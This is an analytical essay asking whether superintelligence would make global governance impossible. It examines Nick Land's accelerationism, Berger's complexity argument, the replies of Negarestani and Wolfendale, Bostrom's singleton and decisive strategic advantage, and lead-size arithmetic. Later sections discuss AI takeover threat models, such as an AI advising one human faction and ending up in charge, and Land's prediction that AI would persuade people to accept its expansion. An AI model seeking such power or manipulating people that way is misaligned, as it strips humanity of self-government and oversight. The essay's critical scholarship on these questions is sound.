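# Would Superintelligence Make Global Governance Impossible?

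## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some writers on technology and politics argue that superintelligence would make it impossible for humanity to govern itself by common rules. By superintelligence they mean AI that is much more capable than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. They reason that such AI would improve itself faster than governments could respond, and that people would lose the power to decide how to run the world. Critics mostly accept that the danger may be real, but they dispute that a danger of unknown size implies a limit that politics could never change.

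Much of the disagreement is about facts, above all how fast AI could improve and how fast states can act. Some of it comes from vocabulary, because "governance" can mean anything from a treaty to a world state, and "impossible" anything from self-contradictory to improbable.

### Self-improvement and take-off

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, describes it in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* as a "runaway feedback loop of accelerating progress". But the process doesn't have to accelerate to meet the definition. If each round of improvement takes more effort than the last, the loop can continue while progress slows.

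Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) instead describes a single artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas), that rewrites its own processes and expands its own hardware. The difference matters considerably for politics. When AI systems do the research in a laboratory, a government can still act on the laboratory's owners, staff and electricity supply, but it has much less leverage over an agent that already controls its own hardware.

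Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes decades. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess 2020) calls these hard and soft take-offs. A fast take-off could still follow gradual progress. Bess expects a messy series of gradual improvements that blurs the line between narrow AI and AGI, and reports that many experts expect accelerating cycles of improvement only once machines cross that line. If so, governments might know for years that a take-off was possible but have very little warning of when it would start, because nobody could say with confidence when machines had crossed the line.

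### How much unity governance needs

In this report, global governance means rules that bind all major powers, with some means of checking and enforcing them. It does not require a world state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) records other definitions. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter defines global governance as collective regulation without coercion, carried out through networks of national officials. That is too loose for this report, since a rule that nobody enforces would hardly restrain a state that expects to win a race. World government is more demanding. For Richard Falk, another international lawyer, it requires at least compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, general disarmament, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A treaty that limits one dangerous technology, with inspectors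 and penalties, falls well short of Falk's list but still counts as global governance.

Political universalism is the broader view that all people can and should live under some common political principles or institutions. Its versions can differ widely.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed three conditions for ending war among separate states. Every state should have a republican constitution, under which the citizens who bear the burdens of war have a say in starting one. These republics should join a federation of peoples that secures its members' freedom but "does not aim to acquire any power like that of a state". And every state should grant foreigners a right to visit, but not to settle or conquer. Kant feared that the laws of a single world monarchy would weaken as its reach widened, and that it would turn into despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

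Kant also wrote that reason points towards an international state embracing all the peoples of the earth, and scholars still argue about how to reconcile the two ideas. On the standard reading, which Kleingeld describes in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kant wanted only a voluntary league. Some recent interpreters hold that he thought a coercive world state was morally required. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* answers them by distinguishing the *Völkerbund*, a federation with its own constitution and functions, from the *Völkerstaat*, a state over states. It argues that the structure of the *Völkerbund* gave Kant grounds to reject the *Völkerstaat*.

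Alexandre Kojève went much further. Born in Moscow in 1902, he gave a celebrated series of lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. He spent his later career as a French trade official working for European integration, according to Love's *Alexandre Kojève and Universal Emancipation*. His theory of history begins with a fight between two people who each want the other to recognise their worth. One is ready to die for this recognition and becomes the master, while the other prefers servitude to death and becomes the slave. The slave's work then transforms the world until a society arises in which all recognise each other as free and equal.

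Kojève called that society the universal and homogeneous state. Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, explains that the state is universal because it includes all of humanity, with no advantage from nationality, and homogeneous because all citizens have equal rights and duties under a classless system of justice. Kojève thought history was heading toward this state. He expected politics in the ordinary sense to disappear once it was reached, since there would be no foreign enemies and no separate group of governors, only administration.

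Global governance requires much less than either scheme. Kant wanted republican government in every member state and a lasting end to war, and Kojève wanted an end to nations. A rule limiting how powerful an AI anyone may build could hold among rival states that agree on little else, even if some are dictatorships. Even Thomas Hobbes, known for the view that order requires a sovereign, thought leagues between states with no power above them "profitable for the time they last". The definition used here is stricter than Kant's in one respect, because it requires some power to coerce members, which his league lacks. Inspections backed by trade sanctions would meet that requirement without creating a world state.

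The claim that superintelligence rules out global governance is hard to prove. Showing that humanity will never form one state or share one idea of justice would not be enough, since many people who have never thought about AI already believe that.

### The claim in steps

The impossibility claim is that superintelligence would make global governance impossible, not merely difficult or unlikely. The best-known related position is that of the British philosopher Nick Land, who told Bauer and Tomažin (2017), in *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, that he prefers political fragmentation to universalism. The impossibility claim can be written out as the following argument.

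1. AI will improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.
2. This process will outrun human institutions or overpower them.
3. No institution can stop the process beforehand.
4. Therefore a common government of humanity, even in the modest form of binding rules, is impossible.

The opening premise has to claim that machines *will* improve themselves. Palladium, in setting out the assumptions behind such arguments, says only that an AGI *may* have unprecedented powers of self-modification. Bess comes closer to a forecast, saying that machines seem likely to reach self-improvement "in the absence of effective regulation". But if self-improvement is likely only where regulation fails, nobody can use that forecast to prove that regulation must fail.

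Superintelligence could outrun an institution or overpower it, and the two claims need different evidence. An institution is outrun when events move faster than it can decide. This depends on the speed of take-off, and a slow take-off would remove most of the problem. An institution is overpowered when it loses the ability to enforce its decisions, however much time it had to make them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the usual reasoning that humans dominate the planet because they out-think stronger animals, and would be in the animals' position next to a superintelligence. It compares this to the British colonisation of Australia, where a society with better technology and organisation seized the land of small, dispersed Aboriginal communities. Human preferences would stop mattering even if the AI were not hostile. An AI could become that powerful over four months or forty years,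 though forty years would give people a long time to prevent it.

The remaining option is prevention, and the argument depends most on the premise that no institution, existing or future, could achieve it. This is the only premise about politics rather than computers. A single treaty that held would refute it. Without this premise, the rest of the argument shows only that people should act early.

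The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion, because a superintelligence that overpowered every government might then impose its own common rules on all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, whether a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. An AI singleton would have rules that bind every major power, and it would enforce them, but humanity would not be governing. The impossibility claim therefore has to mean that people could not govern themselves in common, and its defenders should state this explicitly.

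In 2003 the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that a world state is "inevitable", partly because increasingly destructive weapons leave states as exposed to one another as individuals are without a government. Like the impossibility claim, his argument starts from a technology that no state can face alone, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. The two arguments cannot both be right about what technology makes necessary, and both may be wrong.

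### Four senses of "impossible"

In the strict sense, a thing is impossible when its description contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. Showing that global governance is impossible in this sense would require a proof from definitions alone. No such proof seems to be available. An author could create a contradiction by defining superintelligence as AI that no rule can bind, but would then have to show that an AI people might build would fit the definition. This sense of "impossible" is easily mixed with others. According to Kleingeld, the standard reading of Kant has him rejecting a world federation as "dangerous, unrealistic, and conceptually incoherent". Only the last of these charges alleges a contradiction, since a federation could be dangerous and still be possible.

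Other things involve no contradiction but are ruled out by nature, such as travel faster than light. Leo Strauss, the political philosopher who debated Kojève in print, made an argument of roughly this type. Frost reports that Strauss thought a homogeneous state impossible because people differ by nature in their capacities, so there will always be rulers and ruled, wise and unwise. He did not think nature ruled out a *universal* state, and this frightened him because the subjects of a world tyrant would have nowhere to flee. To establish physical impossibility in the case of superintelligence, one would have to show that no arrangement of people and machines could detect or halt the process in time, whatever anyone built or agreed to. That will be hard to show as long as advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, and buildings and electricity to run them.

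A third meaning is that the task is beyond existing institutions. To test this, one would use historical and comparative evidence to estimate the institutional response time, and compare it with the likely length of the take-off. The response time runs from recognising a danger to having a working rule against it, and includes negotiation, ratification and inspection. If treaties take ten years and take-off takes one, existing institutions fail unless they start well before take-off. Such a verdict always applies to a particular time. Kant wrote that "the positive idea of a world republic cannot be realized", but he was speaking of the conditions of his day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Soviet opposition made the world federalists' programme infeasible after 1945, but the Soviet Union no longer exists. Some present-day realists, who see world politics as a contest for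 survival among states, speak of "unsurpassable" difficulties in setting up authority above the state, but their evidence comes from the record of states so far and does not support so strong a word.

Finally, people often say "impossible" when they mean very unlikely. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for example, found the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a permanent federation of Europe's princes entirely rational, and thought the federation would last forever if it existed for one day. But he did not believe the princes would agree to it, "because men are crazy". A claim that something is very unlikely needs a probability and grounds for it, such as how often states have accepted comparable limits, how strong their interest in cheating would be, and what has changed since. Someone can consistently give a treaty on superintelligence one chance in twenty and still spend a career working for it.

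Writers usually cite evidence that treaties are slow and computers are fast. This evidence bears on the last two senses, but their conclusion often sounds like a claim in the first two.

### Contingent threats and transcendent limits

A contingent threat is a danger whose probability and size depend on facts and choices, so people can estimate it and change it. A transcendent limit is beyond the reach of any political action and holds whatever the evidence shows. A writer is describing a contingent threat if some news would make them more hopeful, such as learning that take-off will last twenty years or that inspectors can reliably find every large computing site. If no news could change the writer's verdict, they are asserting a limit. The objection that an uncertain threat is treated as an absolute limit depends on this distinction.

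"Transcendent" is easily confused with "transcendental", the word preferred by accelerationists, who hold that the self-reinforcing growth of technology and capitalism cannot or should not be held back. Kant distinguished the two. He called the use of a concept *transcendent* when it goes beyond all possible experience, as when a metaphysician claims to prove how the world began. He used *transcendental* for what comes before experience and makes it possible. His main examples were space and time, which we do not learn about by observation because all observation already takes place in them.

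In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land writes that the "deep problem of acceleration is transcendental" and marks "an absolute horizon", using the Kantian term deliberately. He thinks that all deliberation takes time and that the time available is shrinking. The term arguably fits the first claim, since time is a condition of deliberating about anything, but it doesn't fit the second, because how much time remains is an empirical matter. Land himself complains that people mistake the time for decision for a constant when it is a variable. That time could therefore be long or short, and policy might alter it.

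The philosopher Vincent Lê makes a more ambitious claim in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. He defines capitalism as competition that makes improving the means of production an end in itself, and proposes that it is "universal or transcendental", a condition of any goal-directed action. Politics therefore cannot threaten capitalism, he argues, though it can speed the process up or slow it down. Land agrees with much of this at the transcendental level, but replies that societies have contained capitalism, as China did for a very long time. That is a large concession for the question of governance, because even a fifty-year delay, which is consistent with Lê's thesis, would matter enormously to everyone alive at the time.

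Critics object to what they see as the transcendent use of such ideas. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes the end point of Land's story as the rule of "a transcendent force". In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains that Land sets up time and selection as "a voice beyond appeal", so that any objection becomes one more symptom of resistance to the inevitable. Kojève had given a general reason for the same suspicion decades earlier. In a passage that Frost quotes, he denied that any "transcendent" criteria exist for judging a political idea, because a theory resting on them would be always true or forever false. He regarded his own universal state as a project that people would make true, or fail to, through their actions.

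## Nick Land's argument that runaway intelligence defeats political unity

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and philosophers who saw self-regulating machinery in everything from genetics to markets. He left academia, reappeared in Shanghai in the early 2000s, and in 2012 published "The Dark Enlightenment", an essay that gave a philosophical grounding to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers. He now has readers in the AI industry. The *New Yorker* profile that Kritik Bakış republished in March 2026 describes a party for him in San Francisco where young employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked him what would happen next.

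Land makes his case against political unity across essays and interviews, and it varies somewhat between them. He argues roughly that capitalism is already an intelligence that improves itself, and that it grows by exploiting rival powers' failure to act together. He sees politics as the attempt to contain it, which a divided world cannot do because some power will always gain by letting it loose. He also argues that the time left to overcome the division keeps shrinking.

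### Capitalism as an intelligence

Land means the claim about capitalism literally. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, by The Dangerous Maybe, summarizes his basic thesis as the claim that capitalism is the process through which artificial superintelligence becomes actual. On this view, AI began before computers. Land's 1994 talk "Meltdown" starts the story with Renaissance trade and ocean navigation. Markets later "learn to manufacture intelligence", and politics "tries to get a grip".

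Land explains runaway growth through positive feedback. His 2017 introduction to accelerationism gives a thermostat as an example of negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards a fixed state whenever it drifts. Positive feedback pushes the system further away. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each turn starts from a higher level than the last. Land thinks capitalism is nothing more than this circuit. In his view it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He made a similar point in San Francisco when the musician Grimes asked whether people could still turn the machines towards human ends. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

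Land's argument has some merit, since firms that reinvest their profits tend to outgrow firms that don't, and nobody planned the overall result. But people have so far done the work in every part of the circuit, so governments have always had somebody to tax, license or forbid. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian study of Land's concept of capital, finds that he traces real tendencies of capitalism persuasively, but that contradictions in his account give good reason to doubt capital's break from human subjects. Recursive self-improvement would bring that break closer, since machines would take over the research. But it would be a new event, and centuries of economic growth don't show that it will happen.

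Land's definition of capital causes more trouble because it leaves no way for his thesis to be wrong. He writes that anything able to feed acceleration consistently will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that definition, a government laboratory that sped up research would also count as capital, and no discovery could separate technological progress from capitalism. The thesis therefore can't be used to judge whether governments are able to restrain a particular technology.

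### Why Land prefers a divided world

Land told Bauer and Tomažin in 2017 that for about 500 years the main force in history had been the integration of states into larger and more powerful ones. He said universalists had directed this process, believing that the more people lived under common rules, the better. He believed the process was now reversing. He described the Left as the camp of unity and universalism and the Right as that of fragmentation, experiment and competition, and he sides with the Right.

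Land defends this preference by pointing to markets and the natural sciences, which he says work because nobody decides their results politically. A theory fails when experiments contradict it and a firm fails when its customers leave, whatever the authorities want. This kind of testing requires many independent attempts. "Local failures are great," Land said. "Global failures, obviously, not so great." If everyone lives under one set of rules, a mistake hits everyone at once, and nobody can see how a different set would have worked.

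This is a serious argument against a world state, but a much weaker one against a narrow rule on superintelligence, because if an AI escaped control in one country, the failure would probably spread to others. A divided world in which any power may build such a system is also a global experiment, which by Land's own test should be avoided.

Some of Land's hostility to universalism comes from his reading of history. In 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that universalism is a by-product of empire. In his account, the English built trading networks and settlements, then needed a story that would hold very different populations together. *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, by d’Ancona, reports that in a debate with the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin that October, Land said they shared a contempt for modern liberalism as "a globalist,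 universalist, moralistic monster". Even if Land is right about where universalism came from, two governments that despise it could still agree to limit a machine that frightens them.

Land also doubts that there is any "mankind" to protect. He calls the means by which humans defend themselves against machines the Human Security System, and told Bauer and Tomažin that it is built on delusion. In his view, advanced machine intelligence threatens people's belief that they are unified selves, but that belief was already false. Even if he is right, a treaty needs only governments that can make commitments and notice when others break them, and such governments exist whether or not people are unified selves.

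### The Italian city-states

Land's idea most relevant to governance comes from his conversation with Lê, where he says that "Capitalism as a subphenomenon is basically the exploitation of the coordination problem." He means the problem that arises when rival powers might all prefer that nobody took some step, but each gains by taking it first.

Land's example, which he introduces as the crudest version of the story, is northern Italy, where the city-states could not agree on what they wanted. A military engineer could take an invention from city to city until he found a buyer, and a city that turned him away risked facing the invention in a neighbour's hands. In his account, capitalism began by exploiting such disagreements and has done so ever since. He adds an idea that the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari took from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, that every human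 society is a mechanism for fending off capitalism. On this view, capitalism appears when a society fails to contain it.

Land sees similar pressure on the early Soviet Union. The Communist Party had in effect taken ownership of the whole society, and then Lenin let markets back in under the New Economic Policy. Land says Lenin had to, because otherwise the people would have starved and every other country would have taken advantage.

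This argument convincingly explains why one state finds it hard to hold back alone. It applies less well to states that hold back together, because a rule that bound every major power would remove the rivals who punish restraint. Such a rule would not have prevented hunger in Russia, but limiting superintelligence doesn't require abolishing farming or trade.

Land tends to picture either many powers competing freely or one power in control. Global governance, in the modest sense of binding rules and inspection, lies between these. The powers remain separate and compete in most things, but give up one kind of competition. Whether they can do so depends on how easily each can see what the others are doing and on how much a cheat would gain. The Italian cities could not track what an engineer knew. A large data centre is easier for inspectors to detect, although a better algorithm is as portable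 as the engineer's idea.

### Less time to decide

Rival powers need time to negotiate, and Land thinks that time is shrinking. He also thinks institutions are losing the ability to decide anything, which he calls an "implosion of social decision-making capability". He suspects that if a public debate about acceleration is starting, it is "just in time to be too late". In his view, once people finally say they have to do something, accelerationists can only ask why they waited.

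If Land is right, the coordination problem gets worse. Two governments can sometimes settle a dispute in a week, but a hundred need years, so a shorter deadline hurts the larger group more. It would hurt a single world power least, which suggests that Land's argument applies more to divided government than to government as such.

Land offers no measurements. His evidence in 2017 was a list of technologies then arriving, including blockchains, drone logistics and virtual reality, and none of these has stopped governments from functioning. By October 2025 he had a better example. He told Sobchak that even cautious people were now talking about AGI in the range of 2027. That forecast at least includes a date, and measurements of AI progress can support or weaken it.

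The other half of the claim, that institutions are seizing up, is hard to reconcile with what Land said in San Francisco a few months later. Curtis Yarvin, the other leading neoreactionary writer, remarked that nobody knew where things were going. According to Kritik Bakış, Land agreed and added that "muddling through is the world that we are now living in". Governments that muddle through still act, though slowly and often wrongly.

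### Whether politics could win

Lê says that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence in the making, then "Politics is an AI safety project." In this account, social democracy and fascism try to regulate or subordinate capitalism, and communism tries to abolish it. Land agrees, replying that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least strongly analogous. He thinks that ordinary property exists only by permission of some political authority, which could withdraw it. The Chinese Communist Party could tear down the country's markets at any time, he says, and refrains because its leaders are not idiots.

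This is why Land admires Yarvin's idea of sovereign property, which its owner can defend and so needs nobody's permission to hold, as with a state run like a corporation. Lê wonders whether sovereign property might be one more AI safety project. Land says it isn't, because a properly worked-out version would free capitalism from political permission altogether. He thinks the version he wants does not yet exist, so by his own account capitalism is still legally subject to politics.

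They differ over whether the safety project could succeed. Lê thinks capitalism is a condition of all goal-directed action, and so safe from politics. He argues that anyone with a goal needs means, and better means help with almost any goal, so agents end up pursuing means for their own sake. He finds this idea in Nietzsche's will to power and in the economist Ludwig von Mises, and an imperfect version of it in AI safety research, where "instrumental convergence" is the thesis that an intelligence with any goal at all will pursue certain subgoals because they are useful for everything. Lê adds that agents discover which means are better by competing, and he notes that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, two writers known for the thesis, do not say this.

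But only the added claim about competition would count against global governance, and an agent who wants better means does not obviously need rivals. A world government could want better means as much as anyone. Lê also accepts that agents realise capitalism to different degrees, with modern industrial capitalism as perhaps its fullest form. A government could then restrict the modern form, or just its largest computing projects, without changing the conditions of action.

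Land, who accepts much of this, asks Lê what went wrong. He thinks libertarians had shown that unrestrained capitalism was the only system that made sense, yet societies around the world marginalized them. He and other neoreactionaries despaired because politics seemed to be destroying capitalism. Since the arrival of large language models, he thinks that despair was a bit overstated. But he still says that anyone confident that capitalism must eventually win, because nothing else makes sense, is "in some sense deluded".

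Land worries most about China, his example of successful containment. He says a century of humiliation broke its defences, but Communist rule then shut capitalism down again until it escaped under Deng Xiaoping. Land can imagine the West collapsing and China gaining global hegemony. With no competitors left to constrain it, he expects, the Chinese state would build a new apparatus of containment. He does not think this would be a good outcome, at least from the point of view of capital's escape.

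This differs greatly from his early writing. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, reads Land's 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" as saying that politics tries in vain to hold capital back. By 2017 Land was already telling Bauer and Tomažin that "the party of chaos is suppressed by the party of order", citing Nixon's suppression of the hippies and the Thermidorian reaction that ended the craziness of the French Revolution.

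Land's fear of China implies that runaway intelligence is impossible to contain only while rival powers compete, and that somebody might contain it if the competition stopped. Whether it stops depends on wars, elections and treaties, whose outcomes are not fixed. Land's own programme fits this reading, since people rarely campaign to impose a fragmentation that is bound to happen anyway. He imagines competition ending when one power wins, but rivals could also agree to end it in a single field. If a hegemon could contain runaway intelligence, anyone who thinks a treaty could not has to explain why.

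But Lê answers that containment is only politics braking as hard as it can on a track that nobody can leave, and that he still trusts the plan. Land agrees completely and compares the problem to Calvinism, the Protestant theology in which God has ordained everything in advance. From the human side, he says, the future is open, and "Maybe we can surprise God." From God's side that is nonsense, and "the other side is the stronger side". Land suggests that capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back into the present. He also told Sobchak that people cannot command the process and can only cooperate with it.

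Land admits that Calvinists never worked out how human agency fits with providence, and he doesn't work it out either. But any force his argument has against global governance comes from the rivalry between city-states. That rivalry is a contingent threat, which a treaty might remove. Because providence is a transcendent limit, compatible with any length of delay, it gives no reason to expect a treaty to fail next year or in ten years.

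### Berger's unconditional accelerationism

Edmund Berger reached a stronger conclusion in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017). Left accelerationists want to speed up technology to leave capitalism behind, while right accelerationists regard technology and capitalism as inseparable and want more of both. Berger thinks both camps are wrong to look for a collective programme. His position, unconditional accelerationism, is that overarching forces will make any collective political control impossible in the long run.

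Berger, like Land, starts from positive feedback. In Marx's formula M–C–M′, an owner turns money (M) into a commodity (C) and sells it for more money (M′), which begins the next round. The effects spread from one industry to others and then into culture and politics, making society more complex. He draws on Yaneer Bar-Yam, a complex-systems researcher, who describes civilisation as a control hierarchy in which people coordinate through someone above them. As complexity grows, hierarchies give way to networks, and planners see less and less of what they need to see and classify in order to govern.

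The most precise part of the case concerns the homeostat, a device the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built to study how connected systems settle down. Four fully interconnected homeostats, each with twenty-five possible inner states, have 25⁴ (390,625) combined states and could find a stable arrangement in a couple of seconds. A hundred have 25¹⁰⁰ combined states, a number with 140 digits, and Ashby calculated that their search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Synthetic Zero quotes the sociologist Andrew Pickering's account of the homeostat, and Berger infers that flexible or decentralised planning will fail in the same way as rigid planning.

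The numbers are right, but they depend on every unit being connected to every other. If the hundred homeostats were split into twenty-five separate groups of four, each group would settle in seconds. Negotiators do something similar when they discuss one subject at a time with the few states that matter to it. An agreement on superintelligence would initially need only the few states able to build it. A plan to run the whole world economy would be much closer to Ashby's hundred interconnected machines.

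Berger also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He says rulers could restore stability by reducing the number of variables, which would mean restricting the movement of people, goods and money and obstructing technological development. His only objection is that this "does not seem very likely". A treaty against superintelligence would be an obstruction of this kind, limited to one technology, so his argument shows at most that such a treaty is improbable. He doesn't say how long "the long run" is, either. A reader replying below the essay called it "an ontological claim masquerading as practical concern", since all arrangements decay eventually but that doesn't show how long a particular one can last.

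Land's prediction that size would become a liability, with control passing down to smaller firms and finally to individuals, has fared badly so far. According to the profile in Kritik Bakış, building AI infrastructure accounted for almost forty per cent of American economic growth as of 2025, with venture capitalists and sovereign wealth funds paying for out-of-control AI. Because the industry needs so much money, regulators have large organizations to target.

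Land and Berger disagree about what would prevent global rules. On Land's contingent view, the obstacle is rivalry, so ending rivalry would remove it. Berger thinks the obstacle is complexity, so even a world state with no rivals would fail. His version is therefore the better candidate for a true impossibility claim, but he also has more to prove.

### The rationalist replies

In a reply to Land published by Triple Ampersand in December 2025, Reza Negarestani argues that winning a competition does not show that the winner is right. Land holds that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that doesn't. Negarestani is willing to grant this for the sake of argument. "Out-compete is a selection predicate," he writes. "It is not a justification." Prices, similarly, record what happened under particular laws and a particular distribution of power, so they cannot show that either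 is good. He also borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology. A trait may be common among survivors only because it came along with another trait that helped them survive, so a trait's survival does not show what the process selected *for*.

He applies the same standard to superintelligence. Anything that claims authority over people must remain open to challenge and correction, so a machine that nobody can cross-examine has no right to rule, however capable it is. If a machine could bind itself to norms and answer for them, people would owe it recognition in return and could no longer treat it as a tool.

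This criticism works against anyone who infers that runaway AI ought to rule because it will win. It does not affect the coordination argument, which is a prediction about what rival powers will do. Someone can think a race to superintelligence is unjustified and still expect one. The criticism also fits Land less well than Negarestani supposes. Land thinks that Chinese containment might win and that this would be a bad outcome, so he does not take victory as proof of merit.

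Negarestani comes closer to addressing the coordination argument when he discusses institutions. In Triple Ampersand, he follows the organisation theorist Alexander Bogdanov in saying that people can remake the environment in which selection takes place, so competition need not always reward the same conduct. If two systems each make up a large part of the other's environment, they may come to depend on each other so heavily that rivalry stops making sense. He calls for institutions that keep their decisions open to review and repair.

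Negarestani's illustration is a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other, they all starve. A shared rule about the order of picking up forks prevents this without putting anyone in charge. That is a fair model of governance without a world state. But Dijkstra's philosophers have no reason to break the rule. A state that secretly built superintelligence while the others kept their promises might gain a great deal, and Negarestani does not explain what would stop it.

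Peter Wolfendale defends left accelerationism in *The Revenge of Reason* (2025), a collection of essays that Newson (2026) reviews in *Artificial reason*. He rejects the idea that accelerationists should deepen misery to hasten a revolution. In his view, the transition out of capitalism should be long and complex, like the transition from feudalism into it, and people can deliberately speed it up. Land had dismissed this kind of project years earlier, arguing that the distinction between technological acceleration and capitalism is "wholly artificial". Land's objection relies on the definition under which anything that accelerates counts as capital, so Wolfendale need not accept it.

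Wolfendale's main answer to Land is a theory of freedom in which, as Kant held, a free being sets its own goals. People are free in this sense because they can put their commitments into words, notice conflicts and revise what they believe, and this process has no final stage. Wolfendale also draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who sees reasoning as a social practice in which people ask each other for reasons. If Wolfendale is right, history cannot fix people's ends in advance, and Land is wrong to treat human desire as merely a means for capital to grow. The theory is also universalist in an unusually wide sense. Current AI systems are not free, since their designers set their goals, but as Newson explains it, an AGI would be as autonomous as any human.

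Wolfendale also argues that every free being should care about the freedom of others as well as its own. A superintelligence that accepted this would have a reason to leave people room to govern themselves, though it might not act on it. Newson objects that Wolfendale has only renamed what older ethical theories called "the good".

Wolfendale's theory is least developed where the coordination argument applies. Free and rational governments can still fall into a race they all regret. Wolfendale says that people's capacity to change themselves depends "to some extent" on their capacity to do so collectively. Newson sees no reason in his account why this must be so, and says a right accelerationist could treat dependence on others as one more natural obstacle to overcome. She also finds that the book's early political essays give little economic and tactical detail. An answer to Land's city-states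 would need mostly that kind of detail, starting with who inspects whom and what happens to a state that refuses.

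## The argument that a single power would rule, and the argument that none could

Land expects runaway intelligence to come out of a divided world, and he fears a hegemon that might contain it. In Nick Bostrom's best-known scenario, superintelligence ends the division. One project gets so far ahead in AI that nobody can compete, and a single power then settles every question that rival states used to fight over.

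### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the agency at the top of such a world order can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A world republic, a dictatorship or an AI could qualify, but Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that even a moral code could. People who followed the code would favour others who followed it, and if they could monitor one another well enough, holdouts would benefit from joining. A system of treaties could work in much the same way if it had effective enforcement and covered enough of the world's affairs. A treaty that limited only AI would be global governance but would not qualify, because its members would keep control of their own taxes and borders.

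Bostrom's argument therefore implies that superintelligence threatens shared government but could still allow world order. He thinks every singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space that used up its resources. A singleton formed early might also stop any one state or company from seizing a decisive lead, and might share the benefits of new technology more equally.

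Like Land, Bostrom warns that a mistake in a unified world would hit everyone at once. People could not emigrate from a bad singleton, and no other state could intervene. He thinks surveillance and mind control could make such a singleton permanent.

In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, Inoue sorts the possibilities using Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and for whose benefit. A singleton is rule by one, which is a monarchy if its goals include human welfare and a tyranny if they don't. Several competing AI powers are rule by a few, and Inoue calls lasting cooperation among them "theoretically possible but highly improbable". But Inoue defines a singleton as a single AI or the organization controlling it, which excludes Bostrom's world republic. Accepting that definition makes it true by definition that one dominant agency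 would end self-government.

### From a lead in AI to control of the world

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough for "complete world domination". Recursive self-improvement could give one project this advantage. Self-improvement accelerates in that project first, and it pulls ahead of its rivals. The project then turns its lead into weapons, wealth or influence that the rest of the world cannot resist. Finally, it uses its superiority to stop anyone from catching up, so a lead of a few months becomes permanent rule. If the makers had lost control of the AI along the way, the AI would be the ruler.

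Any of these steps could fail. Improvement might slow down, rivals might copy the leader's methods, and a government that could dominate the world might choose not to. Bostrom calls a singleton only "a plausible outcome" of a decisive lead. He thinks it more likely than not that one will form eventually, though partly because political units have been growing since the time of hunter-gatherer bands.

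People who expect a lead to be decisive often appeal to military history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage", and he cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what better technology can do. The American-led coalition routed Iraq's army within weeks, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years, even though he had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

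The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better example for Aschenbrenner's side. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spanish. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

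Such a takeover might be possible even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that a project could still gain a decisive lead under those conditions, though he describes this as one argument among many.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them six months ahead, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. In both cases the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months, but in the second case the leader can do far more in that time.

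Real leads seem to be shorter. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, puts the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be between 8 and 512 times as capable as its rivals. The group later estimated the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A two-month lead would mean a factor of 4 with monthly doubling, or about 1.3 with doubling every six months. The length of a lead also depends on policy. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development suggests that publishing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition.

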